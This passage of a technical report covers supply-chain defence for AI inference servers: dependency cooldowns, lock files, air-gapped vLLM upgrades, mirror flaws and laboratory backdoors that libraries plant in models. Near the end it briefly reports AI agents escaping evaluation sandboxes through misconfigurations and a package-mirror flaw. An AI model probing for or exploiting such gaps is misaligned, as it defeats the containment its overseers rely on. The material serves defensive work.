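Signatures don't address the problem because they identify a package's publisher, not what its code does to a model. Gao and colleagues recommend searching every dependency for code that overwrites another package's variables and having machine-learning experts review the results. Packages seldom need to overwrite each other's variables, so the list might be short enough to review. But the researchers did not test this approach, and an attacker could hide the change in compiled code. The researchers also suggest moving critical software from Python to compiled languages with stronger protections. That would make variables harder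 to overwrite but would not stop AiSpy, which is a compiled extension to a compiled runtime.

Checks inside the same program are also unreliable, because a malicious package can overwrite the checking code. RNGGuard, a tool that Prabhu and colleagues built and tested on PyTorch, finds functions that use random numbers and replaces unsafe ones while the program runs. It should help with honest mistakes, such as predictable seeds, but a hostile package in the same program might be able to overwrite RNGGuard's replacements.

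You et al. tested a hardware device that produces random numbers from quantum effects. It restored normal variety to the generated pictures because the program passed the device's numbers directly to the image generator, bypassing the compromised function. An attacker who expected this could try to replace those numbers as well. The operating system's random numbers would be much cheaper, and the researchers accept them as a weaker alternative.

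For runtimes, Rahaman and colleagues suggest turning off unused extension interfaces and limiting each extension to the data it needs. They also suggest repeating a sample of training steps on a separate system and comparing the results. The comparison is promising because malicious code on the first system can't alter the second. But different systems round numbers differently, so the comparison has to ignore small discrepancies. The compiler experiment shows that a backdoor can depend on discrepancies of that size. Rahaman and colleagues have not built any of these controls for runtimes.

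## Updating at once or waiting

Researchers have seen libraries tamper with models only in the laboratory, so an operator's update policy mainly has to guard against releases that steal credentials and published flaws that attackers exploit. Waiting to update reduces the first risk but increases the second.

Defenders usually catch a malicious release of a popular package within hours, which favours waiting. In March, PyPI's staff quarantined LiteLLM after about two and a half hours, and an automatic system quarantined telnyx in less than four. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) describes two attacks on npm, the JavaScript registry. The malicious versions of axios, a package with over 100 million weekly downloads, were discovered about three hours after release, and those in the s1ngularity attack were live for about four hours. An operator who waited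 a day before installing anything would have avoided all four attacks. But the first recorded attack on LMDeploy came twelve and a half hours after GitHub's advisory, so the same operator could have been attacked before installing the fix.

Many organizations don't wait. Datadog found that half of those it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

### Pins, lock files and cooldowns

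A version pin applies only to the package it names. For example, vLLM 0.21.0 pins PyTorch, but that pin doesn't determine which versions of PyTorch's own dependencies are installed.

A lock file also covers transitive dependencies and records a hash of each file. Tools such as uv, pip-compile and pipenv can create one. PyPI warns that the output of "pip freeze" is not a lock file, because it records only names and versions.

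A lock file protects a project only until somebody updates it. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an AI coding agent that updated the lock file of a machine-learning experiment while the malicious LiteLLM releases were available. The update downloaded and ran the malware. The company's security monitoring did not cover the experiment, so the company noticed the malware through an unusual load on the system.

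A cooldown makes such updates safer, because the installer ignores very recent releases when it chooses new versions. *package managers need to cool down* (2026), a survey of these tools, shows that all three major Python installers (pip, uv and Poetry) now offer one. The table gives the settings for pip, uv and two bots that propose updates to a project's developers. "P3D" means three days.

| Tool | Cooldown setting | How an urgent fix gets through |
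|---|---|---|
| pip, from version 26.1 | `uploaded-prior-to = P3D` | The user lifts the wait by hand |
| uv, from version 0.9.17 | `exclude-newer = "P3D"` | The user lifts the wait by hand, or sets a different period for one package |
| Dependabot | `default-days: 3` | Security updates skip the wait |
| Renovate | `minimumReleaseAge` | Security updates skip the wait |

Pip 26.0 accepted only a fixed date, which helps reproduce an old installation but doesn't move forward with time. According to PyPA's *Announcement* (2026), pip 26.2 also applies the cooldown when it installs from a lock file in Python's standard format.

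These settings cover only what the tool installs. In October, the malicious LiteLLM build also reached operators as a container image, which pip's cooldown does not delay. Dependabot's cooldown can fail for GitHub Actions, the components that projects use in their release pipelines. It measures age from the date of the code change, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown.

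### Why a version number is not enough

A PyPI release can contain many files, such as the source code and separate wheels for different processors and Python versions. Until July 2026, a project could add files to a release long after publishing it. An attacker with stolen publishing credentials could therefore have added a malicious wheel to an old, trusted version. The installer picks the file that best suits the machine, so an operator who had pinned that version could have received the new wheel without changing anything. A lock file with hashes would have blocked the wheel because it would not have contained the new file's hash.

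PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports no known attack made by adding files to an old release. Some projects had relied on late uploads to support new versions of Python, but only 56 of the top 15,000 packages had added a wheel for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. One argument for the rule in the developers' discussion, *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, was that many users don't have hashes to protect them.

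Hashes are still necessary because an operator with a seven-day cooldown may pin a release that can receive new files for another week. The cooldown should help during that week, since pip and uv go by each file's upload time. PyPI also advises users not to rely on the 14-day rule yet, because no standard defines a closed release and installers can't check whether one is closed.

### A small model of the choice

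Suppose an operator installs every update after a delay *d*. The expected damage per year is then roughly:

R(*d*) = *m* × S(*d*) × *L*ₘ + *v* × E(*d*) × *L*ᵥ

Here *m* is the number of malicious releases per year among the packages the server uses, and S(*d*) is the share of them that nobody has caught by the end of the delay. *v* is the number of flaws per year that attackers would use against this server if it stayed unpatched, and E(*d*) is the share they have used by the end of the delay. *L*ₘ and *L*ᵥ are the damage from each kind of incident.

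Defenders caught the four malicious releases above within a day, and attackers exploited the LMDeploy and MLflow flaws within a day of their publication in a major database. On that evidence, waiting one day removes the first term entirely and leaves the second in full. But both sets of cases probably overrepresent fast ones, so the values below, most of which are assumptions, are more moderate than these times suggest.

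| Delay | S: malicious releases not yet caught | E: flaws already used by attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, by definition | 0, ignoring zero-days |
| 1 day | 0.4 (assumed) | 0.5 (assumed) |
| 3 days | 0.3 (assumed) | 0.7 (assumed) |
| 7 days | 0.2 (from a count of ten attacks) | 0.8 (assumed) |
| 30 days | 0.1 (assumed) | 1.0 (assumed) |

For the internet-facing server, *m* and *v* are both assumed to be 1 a year. StepSecurity counted 56 compromises of trusted components in twelve months, and about nine a month since March 2026, but npm was the main target and any one server uses few of the affected packages, so 1 a year may be too high for *m*. CISA added one package that vLLM needs, Starlette, to its catalogue in 2026, which gives some support for the value of *v*. For the isolated server, *v* is assumed to be 0.05, because an attacker must first get inside the network. Damage is assumed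 to be 1 for both kinds of attack, since either can let an attacker run code in the server process.

In a third calculation, the internet-facing server installs security fixes without waiting. The calculation assumes that 10% of malicious releases pass as security fixes and that every flaw attackers use has a public advisory.

| Delay | Internet-facing, everything waits | Internet-facing, security fixes skip the wait | Isolated, everything waits |
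|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 day | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 3 days | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 7 days | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 30 days | 1.10 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

With these inputs, delaying all updates equally barely helps the internet-facing server. A one-week delay prevents 0.8 malicious installations for each one expected, but it allows 0.8 attacks for each flaw that attackers use. The delay therefore helps only if *m* is greater than *v*, and nobody has measured either well. Treating security fixes separately matters much more than choosing between a three-day and a seven-day delay.

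Waiting is better for the isolated server under either assumption about damage. Even assuming that malware there would do only 30% as much harm because it couldn't send stolen data out, the total would fall from 0.30 with no delay to 0.10 after a week.

The model seems to support a 30-day wait, but it leaves out flaws that developers fix without an advisory. For example, nothing marked vLLM's fix for CVE-2026-56340 as urgent until the CVE appeared six months later, so a long cooldown would have delayed the fix while attackers could already look for the flaw.

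The model also assumes that the cooldown and the attackers' work start at the same time, but in practice a cooldown runs from the release and most attackers start from the advisory. PyTorch's developers fixed the weights_only flaw almost three months before disclosing it, so a seven-day cooldown would have ended before the disclosure. For vLLM's CVE-2025-62372, the gap was two days, so the same cooldown would have left a server exposed to a publicly known flaw for five days.

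### How many attacks would a cooldown have stopped?

The estimate for a seven-day wait comes from William Woodruff, who argued for waiting in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025). Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks, and *package managers need to cool down* reports that eight of them had a window of less than a week. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The sample was not random, because it could include only attacks that had been discovered.

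Datadog, which sells tools for finding compromised packages, calculates that waiting 12 hours before updating would have blocked both the axios and s1ngularity attacks. It calls 12 hours an aggressive lower bound and notes that the usual advice is a week.

Some malware lasts far longer. *CHASE* (2026) cites a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Ohm and colleagues found in 2020 that malicious packages stayed available for 209 days on average. Popularity probably explains the difference. A poisoned release of axios or LiteLLM reaches thousands of machines in an hour, and somebody notices, while an obscure package may have few users who could spot the malware. A week without complaints is therefore good evidence that a popular package is safe, but weak evidence for the obscure packages an inference server also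 depends on.

Waiting also fails if the operator's package source keeps a malicious release after PyPI has removed it. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages in PyPI's major mirrors.

Few projects had adopted cooldowns by the spring of 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135 had turned on its cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026. The usual setting was seven days, and none of the 135 had abandoned the cooldown completely by the end of the study. A security checker's warning had prompted many of the adoptions, which suggests that tools' default advice influences developers more than their own estimates of risk do. The study did not test whether the cooldowns stopped any attacks, and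 its figures predate GitHub's decision to make a three-day wait Dependabot's default.

### Why pinning alone does little

An operator might hope to avoid malicious updates by pinning versions and changing them rarely. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) tested this on 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm. They reconstructed each project's full set of dependencies at five dates over a year, once with its real version rules and once with every direct dependency pinned. They then counted the floating links, where one package accepts a range of versions of another and a malicious release could therefore arrive automatically.

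Pinning reduced the average number of floating links only from 432 to 428, because a project can pin only its direct dependencies. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones. Meanwhile, the average number of dependencies with known flaws rose from 2.1 to 2.7.

The effect of pinning depended on the size of the project. In the researchers' statistical model, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of floating links by about −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*), where *n* is the number of packages. That means about 28% fewer floating links in a project with 10 packages and 12% fewer in one with 100. Pinning increases the number of floating links in projects with more than 498 packages, and about a quarter of the GitHub projects were that large.

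This reversal is specific to npm, which can install several versions of the same package side by side. When pins conflict, npm installs extra copies, each with its own floating dependencies. A Python environment holds only one version of each package. In systems with this limit, He and colleagues expect pinning to have a small benefit and cause more version conflicts.

The study counts possible routes of attack, not actual attacks, and treats each route as equally likely. It also assumes that developers never update their pins during the year, so the rise in known flaws is a worst case. The researchers recommend lock files for applications, though the title is easy to misread as a case against them, and 44% of the GitHub projects had one. However, a library's developers can't pass their lock file on to users, so each operator needs to create one for the whole server.

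He and colleagues also simulated a collective defence, in which the maintainers of 100 well-chosen npm packages pin their dependencies and review every update. This reduced the average spread of an attack by 30%. If npm let those packages pass their complete lists of pinned versions to users, the reduction would be 76%. In both cases, the researchers assumed that reviewers recognize every malicious release immediately, which is optimistic.

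### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that a cooldown works only because other people install the malware first and get hacked. This was largely true of LiteLLM in March and of xinference, where users found the malware on their own machines.

Defenders of cooldowns reply that automated scanners and security researchers can examine a new release without exposing important systems to it. Several security companies spotted October's malicious LiteLLM release within six minutes. The review workload also seems manageable. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that checked 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, with two false alarms a day.

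This reply is convincing for malware that behaves like earlier credential stealers, but weaker for quieter code. Datadog points out that scanners need rules for the signs an attacker leaves, and that patient attackers may delay their malware until the usual waiting period has passed. October's LiteLLM malware shows how they could do this. Its component that checked every hour for new code relied on a GitHub file, which Help Net Security reports was still empty on the day of the release. If everyone waited a week, malware that the scanners had missed would infect its first victims a week later.

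If everyone waited to update, malware would be caught at least as well as if everyone updated at once, and scanners would have more time to find it. People also choose different waiting periods, so some would still install a release well before others. Snyk's automatic upgrades, for instance, wait 21 days.

The alternative proposed in the free-rider critique is an upload queue, in which the registry holds each release for everybody while scanners check it. Nobody has to serve as a test subject, and thousands of projects don't each have to configure a cooldown. Some organizations already run private queues. GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese company, holds new PyPI packages for three days and says that none of its users were harmed by October's LiteLLM release, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体*. A queue for all of PyPI would need a fast lane for urgent fixes,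 which attackers would try to use.

### Can malware pose as a security fix?

SecurityWeek reports that Dependabot's three-day wait does not apply to security fixes. An attacker who got malware into a security update would therefore avoid the wait. Dependabot identifies these updates using GitHub's advisory database, which lists the affected and corrected versions of each package, so calling a release a fix in its notes is not enough. The attacker would have to get a false advisory into the database or take advantage of a real one.

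Attackers would probably find it easier to use a real advisory. An attacker who controls a project's release pipeline could wait for a real flaw and publish a malicious version just after the corrected one. A tool that installs the newest version would then install the malware, but one that installs the lowest corrected version would avoid it. Neither tool would protect users if the attacker put the malware in the corrected version itself. LiteLLM's users have reason to worry about this, because the project had both exploited flaws and malicious releases in the same year.

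With pip, the user decides when to make an exception to the cooldown. PyPI suggests naming the exact version and setting the cooldown to zero for that command, but in a new environment this also lets pip install newly released versions of the package's dependencies, which the advisory doesn't cover. uv can waive the cooldown for a single package. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, does so automatically when an advisory covers the installed version, and keeps the cooldown for everything else. An operator using pip can get a similar result by changing only the affected package's version and hashes in the lock file.

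## Running inference software with little or no internet access

An operator can wait longer to install most updates on a server without an internet connection, because an attacker must first get inside its network. How well this protects the server depends on how the operator has isolated it.

A closed network has no connection over which data could leave. Staff bring software in on removable drives or through a data diode, which lets data through in only one direction. A mirror-only cluster can contact just one service outside the cluster, an internal mirror that copies packages from public registries and usually fetches missing ones on request. An offline sandbox runs on connected hardware, and only its settings keep it off the internet.

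### What each arrangement stops

| Attack | Closed network | Mirror-only cluster | Offline sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger on the internet contacts the server | Stopped | Stopped, unless the mirror has a flaw | Stopped while the settings are right |
| A malicious package runs after installation | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Malware sends stolen data out | Stopped, except in files that staff carry out | Stopped, if the mirror is really the only way out | Stopped while the settings are right |
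| Malware fetches more code | Stopped | Stopped, if the mirror is really the only way out | Stopped while the settings are right |
| An authorized user attacks the engine | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

On a closed network, the LiteLLM malware of March 2026 would still have run, but it could not have sent secrets to the attackers. The October version would have checked for new code every hour and failed to connect. A library that quietly altered a model, as researchers have done in the laboratory, would not need a connection.

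A mirror-only cluster protects data almost as well if the operator has closed every other route out. The torchtriton malware sent its data out as DNS queries, so a cluster that still looked up public internet names could have leaked data. New releases also reach such a cluster quickly. While LiteLLM's malicious versions were on PyPI, a mirror that fetched packages on demand and had no cooldown for new releases would have supplied them to any machine that requested them.

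The offline sandbox is the weakest of these arrangements because a single wrong setting is enough to connect it to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that an evaluation environment had internet access even though the company and its partner believed it was offline. An operator can easily check for this before each use by trying to reach outside addresses from inside the sandbox.

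### One vLLM upgrade, from selection to rollback

Suppose the example server is on a closed network and still runs vLLM 0.21.0. Version 0.22.0 would fix the flaw that lets callers in without an API key, but 0.29.0 also contains later fixes. The default build of 0.29.0 uses CUDA 13.0, so the upgrade should not require a new driver family. Its release notes list other changes that could cause trouble, such as removing a video decoder and deprecating an older command for starting the server. The operator has to rely on these notes because nobody preparing an upgrade can read all the code. vLLM 0.20.0 alone contained 752 code changes from 320 contributors.

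The next step is to work out the full set of dependencies and record each file's hash in a lock file. This happens on a staging machine, which has internet access but holds no passwords or data worth stealing. It needs the same type of processor, operating system and Python version as the server, because pip chooses files to suit the machine it runs on.

vLLM's own developers came to rely on lock files after a series of confusing failures. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, describes how a test could pass on Monday and crash on Wednesday because a new release of FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines, had come out in between. The project now tests with every package pinned, including transitive dependencies. People who install vLLM from PyPI don't receive that list, so they may end up with a combination of packages that nobody has tested. The developers build their official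 container image from the same base as their test image, so it is probably closer to what they tested.

vLLM's PyPI page lists SHA-256 hashes for the three files of version 0.29.0, which total 666.9 MB. It shows no attestations, and the developers uploaded the files without trusted publishing. The operator can therefore prove that a file is the one PyPI served but can't check which repository and pipeline produced it. Unless a fix is urgent, the files can wait out their cooldown on the staging machine.

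The next step is scanning, which will find some flaws that have no fix. For example, Intel's notes for its vLLM 0.21.0 image list CVE-2025-69872, a flaw in the diskcache dependency that had no upstream fix. The operator then has to decide whether to accept the flaw, restrict access to the affected function or do without the package.

Scanners also miss new malware, so it helps to install everything on a disposable machine, start the server and watch which files it reads and which addresses it tries to contact. This would almost certainly have exposed both LiteLLM attacks, but it would probably miss a library that only changed numbers inside the model. The scanner itself needs a pinned version and a machine without secrets, because attackers have compromised a scanner before, Trivy.

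Some operators will want to build packages from source on a machine with no network access, to confirm that the build fetches nothing unexpected. This is easy for small Python packages but much harder for vLLM. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikimedia Foundation staff tried to build a vLLM image for AMD GPUs, but the build ran out of memory while using 40 GB. The largest layer of the ready-made image was 5.5 GB compressed, more than the foundation's registry would accept. Most sites with little or no internet access will probably build the small packages themselves and use the compiled files that the vLLM project publishes.

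The operator then tests the upgrade on spare hardware with the same GPUs and models as the real service, because a fault may appear only with certain GPUs and models. vLLM released version 0.20.0 on 27 April 2026 and followed it with new versions on 3 and 10 May. According to Luu, the later two were emergency repairs for problems that the project's tests had missed. One problem broke OpenAI's gpt-oss model when it was split across several NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, and the other made DeepSeek V4 much slower on NVIDIA's GB200. A closed site that had brought in 0.20.0 with a monthly transfer could have waited weeks for the repairs.

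The project has since added speed and accuracy tests for 17 combinations of model and hardware, which it runs nightly and before each release. An operator with a different combination still has to run such tests locally. *Benchmarking with GuideLLM in air-gapped OpenShift clusters* (Hayes and Bathusha, 2025) describes how to do so inside a disconnected cluster. Local tests should also cover security, for example by confirming that the server rejects a request without a key and that no unexpected ports are open.

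Someone who did not prepare the upgrade should review the lock file, the test results and the list of accepted flaws before approving it. The files can then be moved to the closed network. In its instructions for isolated sites, SUSE suggests a copying tool such as rsync, but over a network rsync needs a two-way connection. A site that allows only one-way traffic needs removable drives or a data diode.

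Inside the isolated network, staff check the hashes again and load the files into an internal registry. The model usually doesn't have to be transferred again. For a new model, Red Hat's *Inference serving the model in the disconnected environment* allows either a container image that holds the model or plain files copied to local storage. The hash check can easily miss the cache of compiled code that vLLM saves to start faster. vLLM's security guide warns that the engine loads this cache without verifying it and that some of its formats can run code. An operator who prepares the cache outside and carries it in should hash it with the other files.

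The operator installs the new version on one server first, while the others keep running the old one. The old image, lock file and settings stay in the internal registry so that staff can roll back without another transfer. A rollback also restores the old version's flaws, so any temporary network restrictions that protected the server should stay in place until the upgrade has proved stable.

### Where the delay builds up

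Most of the machine work in this procedure takes hours, but waiting for approval and for the next transfer causes long delays. If preparing an upgrade takes *P* days and transfers happen every *T* days, a fix takes *P* + *T*/2 days on average to arrive and *P* + *T* days at worst. The table assumes that *P* is seven days for an ordinary upgrade and two for an emergency.

| Transfers | Average delay | Longest delay |
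|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 22 days | 37 days |
| Every 7 days | 10.5 days | 14 days |
| Emergency transfer as soon as the fix is ready | 2 days | 2 days |

vLLM's developers aim for a new release every two weeks, so an upgrade that took 37 days would already be two or three releases behind when it arrived. More frequent transfers help more than faster scanning, but each one takes staff time and is another chance for malware to get in.

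Delays can also start long before intake. Iron Bank, the US Defense Department's collection of hardened container images, asks suppliers to show the chain of dependencies that leads to an unfixed flaw. Each project in that chain may have to publish its own update before the fix can reach the image.

A faster process for urgent fixes is therefore worth having even at a site that usually updates slowly. It should change only the affected package and its required dependencies, so that there is less to test. To use it, the operator has to know which fixes are urgent and which machines need them.

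### Finding the systems that need an urgent fix

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The operator creates one for each approved image during intake and records where the image is running. A program can then compare the components with published advisories.

Security advisories are available in a form that can be used offline. OSV's record PYSEC-2026-2017, for instance, gives the first affected version, the first version listed as fixed and every release in between. The record comes from a text file in a public repository, so an operator can copy the whole collection into a closed network every day and compare it with the installed software there. This also means the site never has to send out a list of what it runs.

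For the example server, three of the comparisons would look like this.

| Component | Advisory | Affected versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM 0.21.0 | PYSEC-2026-2017 | 0.5.2 to 0.9.2 | Not affected |
| vLLM 0.21.0 | CVE-2026-48746 | 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 | Affected; update available |
| diskcache 5.6.3 | CVE-2025-69872 | 5.6.3 | Affected; no fix when Intel released its image |

A real comparison returns far more matches than this. Iron Bank's *chore(findings): security-compass/sd-elements/mod_wsgi* lists 130 new findings in a single image unrelated to AI. It gives each finding's EPSS score and shows whether CISA has recorded attacks, so an operator can sort by these columns and look first at flaws that attackers already use.

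That order suits internet-facing systems better than closed ones. EPSS and CISA's catalogue reflect attacks worldwide, while an attack on a closed network is likely to come from an authorized user or a package that passed intake. Flaws that let such an attack take over the host should rank higher there, including GPU driver and container tool flaws that scanners label as merely local.

Checking an SBOM against published advisories misses the same problems as a container scanner, such as bundled libraries and unsafe settings, and it can't detect a flaw that has no advisory yet. Routine upgrades are therefore still necessary even when the list of urgent fixes is empty.

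### The mirror needs patches too

A mirror is a web service that accepts requests from the protected network and often makes its own requests to the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that a previously unknown flaw in a package mirror had let agents in one of its evaluations reach the internet.

The product was Artifactory, which the software company JFrog sells. JFrog lists 43 flaws in it that became public between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with only one in the almost two years before that. Having fewer known flaws did not make earlier versions safer. The rise probably means that more people were looking, since OpenAI also reported other flaws that its models had found.

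Two of the 43 affect the mirror's main function, supplying packages. CVE-2026-69105 could let an attacker without an account make Artifactory store untrusted package content, and CVE-2026-69106 could let a user with few privileges corrupt stored package metadata. Every machine that installed from the mirror could then have received the wrong file. A lock file would limit this danger only if the operator had obtained the hashes before the tampering.

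The most serious flaw, CVE-2026-82329, could let an attacker with network access take control of the mirror under its default settings. JFrog published the fix on 28 August, so operators who had installed the 25 August security release had to update again. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) relays reports that attackers were using the flaw, and CISA added it to its catalogue on 2 September. Two more Artifactory flaws followed on 11 September. JFrog had already protected its cloud customers, but sites that ran their own copy, as a closed network must, had to install the update themselves.

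Updating a mirror on a restricted network can cause problems. JFrog's *Artifactory 7.117.8 Self-Hosted* (2025) warns that one part of that version tried to download resources from a public address at startup and while running. JFrog advised sites that block the address not to install the version. Such sites need to test mirror updates on an isolated machine before relying on them, as they do with engine updates.

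The mirror should have its own section of the network and make outbound connections only to the registries it copies. Its administrators should not use accounts that also control the cluster. A small closed site may not need mirror software, because pip can install from a plain folder of approved files. A folder has far less code for an attacker to exploit, but staff must add each file by hand and remember to remove packages that a public registry has withdrawn.

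### Official guidance, hardened images and laboratory rules

The main official guidance on AI supply chains is voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) revised it in March with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency.

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, New Zealand's copy of the same guidance, recommends hashes or signatures, malware scans, an SBOM, minimal permissions and regular patches for software. For models, it adds safe file formats and a register of approved versions. It also tells organizations to quarantine outside data on isolated systems. It does not repeat that advice for software packages, although the LiteLLM attacks show that it would be just as useful there. The guidance lets each organization set its own priorities and warns that the effectiveness of security tools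 for machine learning "can be hard to verify". It includes case studies but does not measure how much its recommendations reduce break-ins.

Iron Bank's firmer rules, the *Acceptance Baseline Criteria*, set time limits for suppliers to explain each known flaw in an image and then fix or mitigate it.

| Severity | Explain within | Fix or mitigate within |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 days | 15 days |
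| High | 10 days | 35 days |
| Medium | 30 days | 180 days |
| Low | 60 days | 360 days |

These limits are probably stricter than many private companies' practice, but 15 days is a long time for an internet-facing server when the first recorded attack on LMDeploy came within half a day. The limits apply to the images, not to the systems that run them, so a closed site with monthly transfers could receive a corrected image more than a month later. Iron Bank also publishes updates before suppliers have explained all the findings. It marks images that miss the criteria as non-compliant but doesn't delete them, so an operator has to check an image's status as well as its origin.

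Commercial suppliers offer similar products. Chainguard sells hardened images with an SBOM and build records that it says meet SLSA level 3, which vLLM's own release on PyPI doesn't provide. Red Hat supports its version of vLLM in disconnected clusters, but currently only with NVIDIA GPUs. It has also worked with NVIDIA on a GPU driver image hardened to US defence configuration standards.

Long-support branches, such as NVIDIA's R580 drivers, are especially useful at closed sites because each fix comes with fewer other changes to test. JFrog fixed August's critical Artifactory flaw in six release branches, so a site could install the fix without moving to the newest branch. vLLM instead publishes a release every two weeks, and an operator who wants slower change has to rely on a distributor.

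US law may eventually make some of these practices compulsory for defence contractors. A provision of December 2025 orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that the provision sets no date for contractors to comply, and that an earlier set of cybersecurity rules for contractors took years to come into force. A separate provision required the Pentagon to review how it protects its own AI systems and report to Congress by 31 August 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

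Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organizations that test the company's unreleased models that have reduced cyber safeguards to run them without internet access by default. The sandbox may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. It also asks testers to verify the settings before every evaluation and to first have the model try to escape under close supervision.

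| Practice | Required or recommended | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance of March 2026 | Recommended | Case studies, but no measured effect |
| Iron Bank's time limits | Required for an image to count as compliant | Regular scans find flaws in images, but do not measure break-ins |
| Section 1513 framework | Required of the Pentagon; not yet of contractors | Nothing to test until the framework exists |
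| Anthropic's sandbox rules | A commitment that Anthropic asks of its testing partners | Escape attempts and a review of past runs |

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's review of its own recent internal evaluations, so it is self-reported. The review found no case in which a model broke through the company's own sandbox software to reach outside systems. It did find misconfigured settings that models had used, without harm to outside systems. These findings support regular checks more than trust in any one sandbox.

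### Limiting the damage after a break-in

Checks on incoming software will sometimes fail, so an operator also needs to limit what an attacker can do from inside the server. Stored keys and outbound connections are a sensible place to start, because the poisoned packages that reached real users mostly stole credentials.

An engine on a closed network can load its model from local storage and needs neither a Hugging Face token nor cloud keys. In the cloud, the server can use short-lived credentials that allow only the few actions it needs. This would have greatly reduced the losses from March's LiteLLM malware. A short lifetime alone is not enough, since the xinference malware requested the server's temporary credentials from Amazon's cloud. The drawback is that the server depends on a working credential service every time it starts. A gateway such as LiteLLM must also still hold keys to outside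 models, because it needs them to call those models.

Outbound filtering blocks every outgoing connection the operator has not approved. Anthropic now uses it by default on its computing clusters. Filtering would have stopped both LiteLLM attacks from sending secrets directly to the attackers' servers, and it would have stopped the torchtriton attack if it had covered DNS. Somebody has to maintain the list of permitted addresses, and programs that rely on internet access will fail in unexpected ways, as Artifactory 7.117.8 did. OpenAI accepted slower research when it tightened its infrastructure controls in July.

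Engines that download images for their users also need to restrict where those images come from. vLLM has one setting that limits downloads to named domains and another that refuses redirects to different addresses. A similar domain list in LMDeploy would have blocked the attacker who tried to make it contact internal systems. With such a list, users would have to upload images from other sites themselves.

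vLLM's guide also tells operators to put traffic between an engine's machines on a separate network. A firewall should expose only the port for users' requests, and a reverse proxy, a server that filters requests before they reach the engine, should permit only the addresses that users need. Without the proxy, someone who can reach the server may be able to pause it or change the model's weights even if the operator has set an API key. A separate network would also have kept the ShadowRay attackers out of Ray clusters. The extra network takes work to set up and makes faults harder to trace. It gives less protection once an attacker controls the primary machine, from which the flaw that vLLM's developers left unfixed could lead to the others.

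New models can easily use safe formats such as safetensors, which the March guidance says rarely have significant downsides. Older pickle files are harder to deal with because converting them usually means loading them, which should be done on an isolated machine. The guidance cites 2025 research that found malicious model files on popular sharing sites, where security checks had not flagged them. Safe formats would make such files harmless to load, but they don't protect against malicious templates or Python code that may come with a model.

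Removing unused packages from a server reduces the number of flaws to track and the amount of data to transfer. It would also have protected the FutureSearch engineer whose code editor fetched the malicious LiteLLM release for a plugin, if the engineer could have done without the plugin. However, rare requests can fail if they depend on the removed code. Removing whole packages and optional features is safer than cutting functions out of compiled libraries, because a missing package usually produces a clear error during testing.

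Running GPU containers inside a virtual machine isolates them more strongly, because an attacker who escapes a container reaches the virtual machine's kernel and not the host's. At the cloud providers where the first NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw exposed shared clusters, giving each customer a separate virtual machine would probably have confined an attacker to one customer's machine. Virtual machines use some extra memory, make it harder to share GPUs between customers, and add systems to patch, since each needs its own GPU driver. The software that runs them can also have flaws. Anthropic has moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and now has unreleased models search that isolation layer for weaknesses.
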